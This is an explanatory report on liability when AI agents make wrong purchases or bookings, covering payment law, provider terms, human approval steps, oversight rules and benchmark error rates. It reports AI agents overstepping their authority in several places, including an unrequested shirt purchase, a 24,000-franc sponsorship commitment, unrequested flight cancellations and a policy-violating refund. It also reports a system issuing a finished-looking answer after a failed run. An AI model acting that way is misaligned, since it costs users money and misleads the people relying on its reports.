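People who spot a wrong charge usually call their card issuer first. US law protects them well against *unauthorised* payments. Once the customer gives notice, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit their liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For debit cards and other electronic transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E typically limit it to between $50 and $500, depending on how soon the customer reports the problem. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks add "zero liability" rules, under which the customer usually pays nothing.

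According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuer can recover the money through a chargeback, which passes the loss to the merchant's bank and normally on to the merchant. The merchant can resist the chargeback by producing enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment.

Who bears the loss depends on whether the transaction counts as unauthorised. Regulation Z defines unauthorised use as use by someone other than the cardholder who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and without benefit to the customer. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or access code, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it.

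Neither definition fits an agent well. If a thief steals card details from an agent's provider and buys a television, the purchase is plainly unauthorised. But the traveller in the Florida hotel case has a weak claim, because they asked the agent to book a hotel and gave it the means to pay. A bank could treat the agent as the traveller's tool, in which case the traveller made the payment. It could also treat the agent like a friend who borrowed the card, in which case the traveller probably authorised the payment or supplied the access.

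The hardest case is Luitel's example of an agent that bought a shirt after its user had told it only to look. She never gave it actual authority to buy. If the agent used a credit card, the dispute may depend on whether it had apparent authority, since the shop saw a valid order from her account. If it used a debit card, the bank may reply that she gave the agent access and never told the bank to stop accepting its payments. A careful record of her instruction would help her in a dispute with the agent's provider but might not be enough to get a refund from the bank.

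Customers can also dispute payments they authorised if the seller did something wrong, such as failing to deliver the goods or sending goods that differ from their description. The Florida hotel supplied exactly the room the agent ordered, so its booking record is a complete defence. The traveller's complaint is that the order didn't match the request, but the hotel never saw the request and can hardly have breached it. The user therefore tends to bear the loss when an authorised payment buys the wrong thing, though usually not when a payment is fraudulent.

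Some travellers will call the booking unauthorised anyway. If the hotel can't prove the traveller gave permission, it may lose the chargeback and be left with an empty room, although it did nothing wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants who fear such disputes to block agents with the tools they already use against fraud.

The payment industry spent much of 2026 working on ways to prove that a customer had given an agent permission to buy. Visa, Mastercard, Google, OpenAI and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, all moved to publish open protocols for purchases by agents that year, according to Emma Banymandhub, chief executive of the UK's Payments Association, quoted by TechRound. She also said that the question of who bears the loss when an agent gets a transaction wrong "remains unresolved". Better records should settle more disputes about whether a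 payment was authorised, but they won't help a traveller who gave permission and got the wrong hotel. They may even weaken the traveller's case, since the hotel can use them to defend the charge.

### What the provider's terms leave over

If neither the hotel nor the bank pays, the traveller can seek compensation from the company that provides the agent or runs the booking platform. That company is probably the most natural target because its product made the mistake, but its terms of service will usually include provisions for such claims.

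Morgan Lewis finds that consumer terms often disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of third-party information, make the traveller responsible for reviewing confirmations, and limit liability to the amount the customer paid for the service. The limit matters most when the service is cheap. Someone who pays $20 a month for an agent that can spend thousands might recover $20 for the lost $600 room, or at most a few months' fees, depending on how the clause defines the amount paid. If the concierge was free, the limit could be zero.

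Whether such clauses hold depends on the applicable law, and a company that misstates a price or cancellation policy may break consumer protection law regardless of its terms. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform services for consumers with reasonable care and skill, and they can't exclude that duty by contract. The traveller would still have to show that guessing "Florida" fell short of reasonable care, and few people will go to court over a hotel room.

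Some providers may promise to reimburse booking errors. Morgan Lewis advises them to define which errors qualify, how quickly the customer must report them, and whether the payment covers only the original charge or also the replacement room, change fees and ground transport. It expects providers to exclude cases where the customer supplied incorrect information or later changed plans. It also expects ambiguous instructions to be among the hard cases. A customer who asks for "Naples" without naming the country has not supplied incorrect information, but a provider could easily argue that the customer caused the problem.

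The provider often has a weak contract of its own with the company whose language model it uses. Stern and Greenwood found that many such companies' terms put a great deal of liability on the business that builds the agent. Some require one-way indemnities, in which the builder promises to cover the model company's losses and gets no such promise in return, and leave the builder's liability uncapped for certain claims. A small concierge company may therefore be unable to recover any of the $600 from the model company, which gives it a strong reason to keep its own liability cap low.

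A liability cap also weakens the provider's incentive to prevent mistakes. A company that owes at most $20 for a wrong $600 hotel booking has little financial reason to pay staff to check bookings, apart from the risk of losing customers. The traveller, who could lose the other $580, has much more reason to check.

Merchants don't agree on a fairer arrangement. The Payments Association asked UK online merchants who should be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an AI agent. TechRound reports that 24% said it would depend on the circumstances, 21% preferred shared liability, and only 18% would hold the AI vendor responsible. The purchase was hypothetical, and merchants have an interest in the answer. But 58% of merchants believed that agents had already bought things through their systems, so some may soon have to settle a real dispute.

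### Laws about AI and liability

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0. It became law on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

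The law bars that defence but does not create a new right to compensation. The text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) expressly keeps other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A Californian traveller who sued the concierge company would still have to prove negligence or some other legal wrong. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* sets out the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The company could not argue that the concierge acted autonomously, but it could still argue that the traveller was partly at fault for not naming the country.

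The word "used" also means AB 316 can work against consumers. If a personal agent floods a small shop with false orders and the shop sues the agent's owner, the owner can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense either.

Proposals in Congress would go further and put liability on developers. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts presented a draft called the CLAIM Act, which is meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

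Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), concentrates on safety rules for the most advanced models and mentions civil penalties but not compensation for people whom a model harms. There was a discussion draft by 4 December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Congress has not passed the Act, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Jacobs describes it as a floor that would let states adopt stronger protections, so a law like AB 316 could presumably coexist with it.

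Even if Congress passed the liability clause as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Naples traveller might get nothing, because someone who asks an agent to book a hotel is its user and probably not a third party. The hotel in Florida is a third party, but it has been paid.

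## How a human check changes who is liable

Now suppose the concierge had stopped before paying and shown the traveller "Hotel in Naples, Florida, two nights, $600, nonrefundable", and the traveller had tapped "Approve" while getting off a bus. The mistake is the same as before, but the approval weakens nearly every argument the traveller had for getting the money back.

### Approval can move the loss

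The approval lets the hotel show that the traveller agreed to the Florida booking, so it no longer has to argue that "book a hotel in Naples" gave the agent authority to book there. The approval also weakens the traveller's argument that the booking was a mistake. Under section 154 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, people bear the risk of a mistake if they knew they had only limited knowledge of the facts and treated it as enough, which fairly describes a traveller who approves a screen without reading it. The concierge's provider benefits too, because, according to Morgan Lewis, a provider may refuse to reimburse a traveller who approved an accurate confirmation without reviewing it.

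In most of the US, giving a person a chance to check for errors can affect who pays, even if the person doesn't use it. *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, Arizona's version of Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, covers individuals who make an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. They may undo the result if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms.

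A customer who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated website, and so orders eleven kettles, can cancel the order if it goes straight through. If the site first shows "11 kettles, $440" and asks her to confirm, she loses this special right, whether or not she reads the screen. She then has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which gives her much less protection. A business therefore has a reason to add a confirmation screen even if the screen catches hardly any errors.

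The rule fits badly when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. It covers errors "made by the individual", and the traveller's agent chose Florida by itself. It also requires the individual to be dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. The official comment treats an agent's own mistake as a system error and generally leaves it to the law of mistake. But Stern and Greenwood think the rule lets customers reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error. They add that a customer who had the chance and didn't use it has arguably ratified the purchase, or adopted it as her own.

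The narrower reading fits the words better, but some cases remain open under either reading. If a hotel chain supplies the concierge and the traveller types "Naples" meaning Italy, the traveller has arguably made an error in dealing with the chain's agent. If the traveller's own agent clicks through the hotel's confirmation page, the hotel has offered an opportunity to correct the booking, but no human has seen the page. Stern and Greenwood also ask whether any agent's purchase is final before the user has had time to review it, and how much time would be reasonable.

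Another part of section 10 may help more. If two parties have agreed on a procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, the one that did can undo an error the other would have caught by following it. According to the official comment, this covers machine errors as well as human ones. Suppose a shop agrees to phone a customer about any order of more than ten items, then ships 100 self-heating mugs that her agent ordered, without calling her. She could probably cancel because the shop skipped the check. Few shoppers have such an agreement, though a company that buys supplies through an agent could ask for one.

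### A check as evidence of reasonable care

A provider that lets its agent spend customers' money without asking them may be negligent, which means that it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man employed to look after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people owe a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

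B < P × L

He concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours. The formula thus comes from a dispute about whether a human should have been keeping watch.

Suppose again that an agent gets one hotel booking in fifty wrong, and that a wrong nonrefundable room costs $600. The expected loss is $12 a booking. If the traveller's time is worth $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents. Even a check that catches half of the wrong bookings prevents an expected loss of $6 a booking, so reasonable care calls for the check.

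The formula can also excuse a business from checking more thoroughly. A travel agency employee who spends twenty minutes researching each hotel again costs $10 at the same rate. She would have to catch more than five wrong bookings in six to justify the expense. (A full calculation would also count the cost of putting right the errors she finds.)

Courts rarely do this calculation. They usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, and in a dispute over one hotel room nobody is likely to have a reliable figure for P. Many American states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a traveller may have to sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation instead. Still, the formula helps explain why omitting an approval step looks careless, since a confirmation screen costs the provider very little per booking and the user can read it in a minute.

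*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a standard of care for companies that develop agents. The agent would have to describe any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or involves a lot of money, and get the user's confirmation before taking it. One of Yao's cases is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and then went to sleep. By morning the agent had agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

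At 50 cents a check, asking Heyneman first would have been worthwhile if the chance of an unwanted commitment of that size was greater than 1 in 62,000. Waiting for him to wake up would also have cost something, but hardly thousands of dollars.

Yao would hold the developer or deployer responsible if they let the agent make such deals without spending caps or confirmation. A court might reduce a user's claim for the user's own negligence if the user knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay or ignored a clear confirmation screen. If a California court found the Naples traveller 60% at fault, the traveller would recover $240 of the $600 from a negligent provider. In the many states that bar claimants who are mostly at fault, the traveller would recover nothing.

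A provider must also be able to prove that it asked for approval. Yao wants developers and deployers to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and permissions, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing.

### Where the law requires oversight

The law requires human oversight of some AI systems, regardless of the result of the Hand formula. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

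Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Baum and colleagues argue that a deployer can oversee an agent effectively by setting its limits in advance, defining triggers that bring in a person, and inspecting its records afterwards. A bare "Approve" button probably wouldn't be enough, because the person pressing it couldn't interpret what the agent proposed to do.

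These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley reports entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

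Ordinary travel booking isn't on the Annex III list, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, so the Naples concierge won't need Article 14 oversight even in 2028. The classification depends on what the agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, while one that answers customers and processes refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules. If the concierge also judged whether a traveller was creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that part of its work would probably be high-risk.

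Even then, the traveller couldn't use Article 14 to recover the $600. A provider that breaks it can be fined, but the Act doesn't give customers a right to compensation.

### A duty to verify that courts already enforce

Lawyers have a much stricter duty. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

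Many more cases have followed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the US, according to the legal-data company Vaquill.

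These are decisions, not sanctions, and most of the American ones involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 of which recorded a professional sanction such as a suspension. In the 158 entries that gave a meaningful dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

Lawyers who use a better tool still have a duty to check its output. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product sold to lawyers, and the Sixth Circuit said the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. It also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

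Lawyers' duty to check citations is easy to defend under Hand's formula because errors are common, a fake case can damage a client and waste a court's time, and looking up a citation takes a few minutes. Lawyers also have the training to recognise a bad citation, a database to look it up in, and the power not to file. A traveller asked to approve an AI agent's action on a screen may have only the power to refuse it.

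In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer on Charlotin's list discovered the fake cases before a hearing, didn't alert the court, and falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

### Somebody to blame

A human check can expose the checker to blame for failures that other people caused. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the checker to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who has limited control over a complex automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

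At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading indirect one and shut off pumps that were keeping the reactor cool. Press coverage focused on their error and paid less attention to the confusing controls and a filter problem that managers had ignored.

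Elish's more recent example is closer to an approval step. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged Uber. The investigation raised concerns that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not blameless. But people are bad at the job Uber gave her, which was to watch a machine that usually works and take over within seconds when it doesn't.

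*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the argument to current AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that could harm the patient, the blame falls on the nurse whose job is now to catch such mistakes.

Elish writes about public blame and leaves legal liability aside, but the person blamed may not be the one who is liable. Under vicarious liability, a travel agency clerk who approves a wrong booking may lose her job while the agency pays for the hotel. A consumer who approves a wrong booking has no employer to pay for it. Elish also points out that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A traveller who remembers tapping "Approve" might never complain, even if the screen didn't show which country the hotel was in.

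Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring oversight can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 policy documents and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms' mistakes, although most research suggests that people do this badly. In Green's view, the rules reassure the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and shift responsibility from the officials and vendors who chose it to the employees who operate it.

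In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed rather than the technology, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green recommends improving an algorithm that can't be trusted without frequent human corrections, or no longer using it.

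That argument is strong for arrests but weaker for hotel bookings. Unlike the man in Detroit, who didn't choose the system and couldn't inspect the match, the traveller chose the concierge and can check the booking before it goes through. An agent that gets one booking in fifty wrong can also be well worth using if somebody catches most of the expensive mistakes. Green's point about responsibility applies better to hotels. A provider shouldn't be able to advertise its agent's accuracy and then blame the customer for trusting it.

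The natural reply is that someone who could have stopped an action should answer for letting it happen. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't be. Baum and colleagues avoid the need for a scapegoat by distinguishing having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. The person in charge of an agent owes an explanation when it does harm, but may be able to show that they did nothing wrong or couldn't reasonably have known better. The provider may also have to answer for the same harm, and an answer from one party doesn't excuse the other from giving its own.

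This works well for explanations, because two parties can each owe one in full. The $600 is different because any part the traveller bears reduces the provider's share. To divide it fairly, a court would need to know how much power the traveller really had, and a record of the approval isn't enough to establish that.

### Checks that barely check

Suppose the traveller tapped to approve only two seconds after the screen appeared, according to the log. The hotel can usually still rely on the approval, because people who sign without reading are generally bound under contract law. The provider can also argue that it showed a clear screen and the traveller chose to ignore it.

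A customer's two-second tap can bind them to a hotel booking, but a tap that quick would be almost worthless as oversight when a business has a duty to provide it, for example when refusing a loan. European data protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Green quotes guidance from European regulators that human involvement must be more than "just a token gesture", and from the UK regulator that a rubber stamp doesn't count.

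Who set the pace of the checking also matters. If a travel agency expects an employee to approve 1,200 bookings in an eight-hour shift, she has 24 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. The log would then be better evidence that the agency was careless than that she was.

A reviewer may also have enough time but too little information. Suppose the traveller studied the screen for a full minute, but it showed only "Hotel in Naples, two nights, nonrefundable". Yao thinks a court should ask whether the person had what they needed to exercise independent judgment. If a system hides its uncertainty or its sources, Yao would move liability towards the developer, by analogy with a consultant who presents a guess as a fact. If the system discloses them and the user ignores them, more of the fault lies with the user.

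Here the developer should bear most of the loss, because the agent had chosen Florida and the screen didn't show this. That helps the traveller in a claim against the provider but probably not in a dispute with the hotel, which had no control over another company's screen. The traveller would have to pay the hotel and then try to recover the money from the provider, whose terms may limit what it owes.

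Those terms may also require the traveller to verify every detail, even though the service is advertised as hands-free booking. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users now bear almost the entire burden of oversight, and mostly lack the tools for it. To comply, the traveller would have to open the hotel's website and compare the address, dates, price and cancellation policy with the booking. If that takes ten minutes, it costs $5 at the earlier rate. For a $600 room with an expected loss of $12, even this check could be justified under the Hand formula, provided the traveller caught at least half of the errors.

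The provider could get much of the same protection from a clear one-minute confirmation screen, which would take a tenth of the traveller's time. A clause that leaves the checking to customers is a poor substitute. Yao would let users give up some protection, but only through a waiver that is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, and a sentence deep in the terms of service is none of these. Air Canada's similar argument failed in *Moffatt*, and a provider that sells hands-free booking would find it even harder to make, because it has told its customers that they don't need to check.

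## How often agents make mistakes on bookings and transactions

The one-in-fifty error rate in the hotel example was an assumption. Real figures are hard to find. Researchers regularly test agents on bookings and purchases, but they mostly measure how often an agent succeeds, and the share of tasks an agent fails is not the same as the share of its bookings that are wrong.

### Failed bookings and wrong bookings

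If 100 travellers ask an agent to book a hotel, it might book the right room for 85 of them, book the wrong room for five, and tell the other ten that it couldn't finish, perhaps because a payment page wouldn't load. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) would score this agent at 85%. But the agent completed only 90 bookings and got five of them wrong, so its error rate on completed bookings, q, is 5/90, or about 5.6%.

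The ten travellers without a booking lose a few minutes and try again. A human check could have helped only the five who got the wrong room, because the other ten had no booking to check. The 85% score alone doesn't show how many wrong bookings an agent makes. An agent with that score would get 15 bookings in 100 wrong if it never gave up, and none wrong if it gave up on every task it couldn't do.

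Both kinds of failure turn up in τ²-Bench Airline, a test in which the agent works as an airline's customer-service representative. It has a policy manual and tools for searching flights, changing bookings and issuing refunds, and a language model plays the customer. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, from a company that routes requests to many AI models, describes three failures by GPT-4o mini, an old and small model:

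- The customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund.
- The agent proposed payments that didn't add up to the ticket price. It got the same error message every time and retried dozens of times, until it hit the limit of 200 steps.
- The agent made all five changes the customer wanted, but said they saved $14,965 when the correct figure was $23,553.

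All three runs score zero, but only the cancellation is a wrong action that an approval step might have stopped.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, separately counted the runs in which an agent changed the database when it should have changed nothing. Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both older models, through airline and retail tasks 2,160 times and recorded every database change. Without extra safeguards, the agents made this mistake in 11.1% of runs (19.3% for airline tasks and 0.8% for retail). The retail rate may be lower simply because fewer retail tasks called for no change.

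Even the 19.3% is not q, because it leaves out cases where the agent was right to change a booking but changed it to the wrong date, and it includes runs where the agent changed nothing in the total. Correcting for either would raise the figure. However, the test contains many requests that the agent should refuse, and ordinary travellers probably make fewer of them.

Results for newer systems are similar. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen of them on 555 customer-service and sales tasks, 165 of which included something the agent must not do. On those 165 tasks, the systems failed 33.2% of the time but broke a prohibition only 8.8% of the time, including attempts the software blocked. In most of the other failures, the agent avoided everything forbidden but didn't do the permitted part properly. Some of those failures will also have involved wrong actions, such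 as refunding the wrong amount.

Wrong actions can be hard to detect. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, an agent checked out a $15.50 order twice. Its reply to the customer was fine, and it had taken the required actions in the right order. The mistake showed only in the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For the four systems they analysed this way, grading only the replies would have raised the measured success rate by about 11 percentage points.

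The mistake may come from a tool the agent uses. *RITE* (2026) tests shopping agents with tools that return wrong business data and no error message. If a hotel's system lists a nonrefundable room as refundable, the agent can book it with no sign that the listing is wrong.

People can also disagree about whether an action was wrong. In an airline task in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an agent correctly recognized that it couldn't change a customer's basic economy ticket, so it offered to book a separate $54 flight from New York to Detroit. The simulated customer typed "yes". The paper counts the booking as an error because the task didn't call for one, but a real customer who agreed might have been happy with it. If not, the approval step failed to prevent a mistake.

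### How errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds reliable. If its errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, it gets all the steps of a twenty-step task right with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

and so fails nearly one task in five. The same arithmetic applies to repeated tasks. A traveller whose agent books correctly 95% of the time has a 66% chance of eight correct bookings in a row.

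Researchers measure this kind of consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i, then pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 31% all three times. Pass@3 may be more useful for a programmer who can run three versions and keep the one that works, but a traveller whose agent booked three nonrefundable flights would have to pay for all of them.

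*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the ordinary success rate to measure robustness. An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, no matter how many it fails.

Real agents' failures are partly random and partly repeated on the same tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system in Banerjee and colleagues' test, averaged an 85.5% success rate over three rounds. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, it would have passed about 63% of the tasks all three times. It passed 78%, so its failures were concentrated on certain tasks.

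*Divergent Paths* (2026) covers more attempts, with 50 at each of 200 airline, retail and telecom tasks. GPT-5 mini sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 123 of the tasks. On the other 77, it either succeeded every time or failed every time, which would be almost impossible if every task were equally hard for it.

This matters to a traveller because two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to use. An agent that fails one task in ten at random has only a 43% chance of getting eight in a row right. Another might book new flights perfectly but always fail when it has to change a trip with several legs. If one task in ten is such a change, this agent also succeeds 90% of the time, but a user who knows about the problem can make those changes personally.

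*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) reports that agents' failures on airline tasks are concentrated in changes to reservations, including cancelling and rebooking, using payment methods in the right order, and coordinating changes across several bookings. A simple new booking is therefore probably safer than an agent's average score suggests, and a complicated change is probably riskier.

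Errors within a single task aren't independent either, because later steps build on earlier ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. The concierge that booked Florida and then a flight to Rome would be a similar case.

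A language model did the annotation for this study, and most of the runs involved research questions rather than bookings. The study also covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice and correct their mistakes. When they do, the success rate on a twenty-step task can be higher than the 82% above.

One of its findings also complicates the distinction between a failed run and a wrong answer. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, a content filter crashed the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so the user got what looked like a finished job instead of seeing that the run had failed.

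### Scores in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline test with 80.0%, followed by Qwen3.5 397B with 79.5%. The *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, a copy of the table, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%. GPT-5.1 is much older than the Claude and Gemini models, and a year of progress has probably made some difference to how well models book flights.

More likely, some of the remaining failures come from the test itself. OpenRouter notes that the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early, and that the scoring program checks for exact text. An agent that says "$23,552.50" fails if the expected text is "23553". The test can also overstate performance, because an agent that does nothing passes the tasks that call for a refusal. OpenRouter reports that the top models fail roughly one task in five, but this doesn't mean that they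 would get one booking in five wrong.

Scores were much lower in 2025. On the original version of the test, Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* recorded 44% for Claude Opus 4 and 36% for GPT-4.1. Researchers have since corrected some of the tasks, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, and better agents account for only part of the difference.

Banerjee and colleagues published scores for retail, travel and payments in October 2026. These are the percentages of tasks that some of their systems completed with every requirement met, in the first round:

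| Model | Retail (95 tasks) | Travel (93 tasks) | Payments (73 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.6 | 81.7 | 94.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.4 | 78.5 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 79.6 | 95.9 |
| Inkling Small | 84.2 | 83.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 81.1 | 71.0 | 65.8 |

Inkling Small had the best travel score but came ninth overall, so a general ranking is a poor guide to which agent should book a holiday. However, each column has fewer than 100 tasks, so a difference of two or three points could easily be luck.

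The software around a model also affects how often an agent succeeds. In *RealWorldShop*, a September 2026 test of shopping agents, a base model succeeded on 65% of requests for a single, explicitly described item. Further training raised that to 75%, and the complete agent reached 91%.

Those agents mostly work through tools built for them. Computer-use agents operate ordinary websites and programs, as a person would, and their results depend heavily on how long the task is. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists a success rate of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 on the original OSWorld tasks, which take about 30 actions each. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take more than 300 actions on average and typically take a person over an hour and a half. In one of them, the agent has to open a hotel's booking page, select the deluxe suite and stop before entering personal details.

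Steel.dev, which tracks these results, lists two scores for many models. One gives partial credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches, and the other counts only tasks it finishes completely. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but only 41.7% for full completion, on tasks and grading Anthropic had modified. Meta reported 66.9% and 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3. The full-completion score is the relevant one for bookings, because an agent that gets the dates and price right but the city wrong could still earn most of the partial credit.

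Newer models do even better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 89.3% for that model and 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon on part of OSWorld 2.1, though these are again partial scores. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, up from 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Scores are rising so quickly that any a buyer looks up may already be out of date.

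*OSWorld2.0*, the paper behind the longer test, reports that earlier models such as GPT-5.5 failed because they lost track of constraints, guessed when they could have asked the user, and didn't verify their work. These habits tend to produce wrong actions rather than visible failures. The models rarely had trouble with clicking and typing.

The closest thing to a wrong-action rate for current models comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026. OpenAI gave several models computer tasks selected to provoke harmful mistakes, and turned off protections that its users normally have, including the rules on when to ask for confirmation. It reported bad-outcome rates of 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

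These figures come from a company comparing its new product with rivals, and they don't give an error rate q for hotel bookings. Ordinary requests should lead to fewer harmful mistakes than tasks chosen to provoke them. But a test for damage may not count an otherwise correct booking in the wrong city. The ninefold gap between two OpenAI models suggests that wrong actions can become much rarer from one model to the next.

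### What has gone wrong in use

Outside the laboratory, the only evidence is individual cases. They can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many bookings went right, but they show how quickly people notice a mistake and whether they can undo it.

The complaints about Instinct, the assistant that cancelled a user's flight, come mainly from users' posts on X, which Direct Message News collected in September 2026. The user had asked only for the cancellation terms, but the agent cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. In the restaurant case, a man in Los Angeles paid $200 because of a booking he had never authorised. A third user temporarily lost his account with the reservation service Resy after the agent flooded the service with booking attempts. The article cites Business Insider for this incident.

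If an agent cancels a flight by mistake, the passenger usually gets an email within minutes but may have to pay a higher fare to get the seat back. A restaurant booking that nobody asked for is easier to overlook. The user can often cancel it for free if they notice in time, but will already have paid if they first see it on a card statement.

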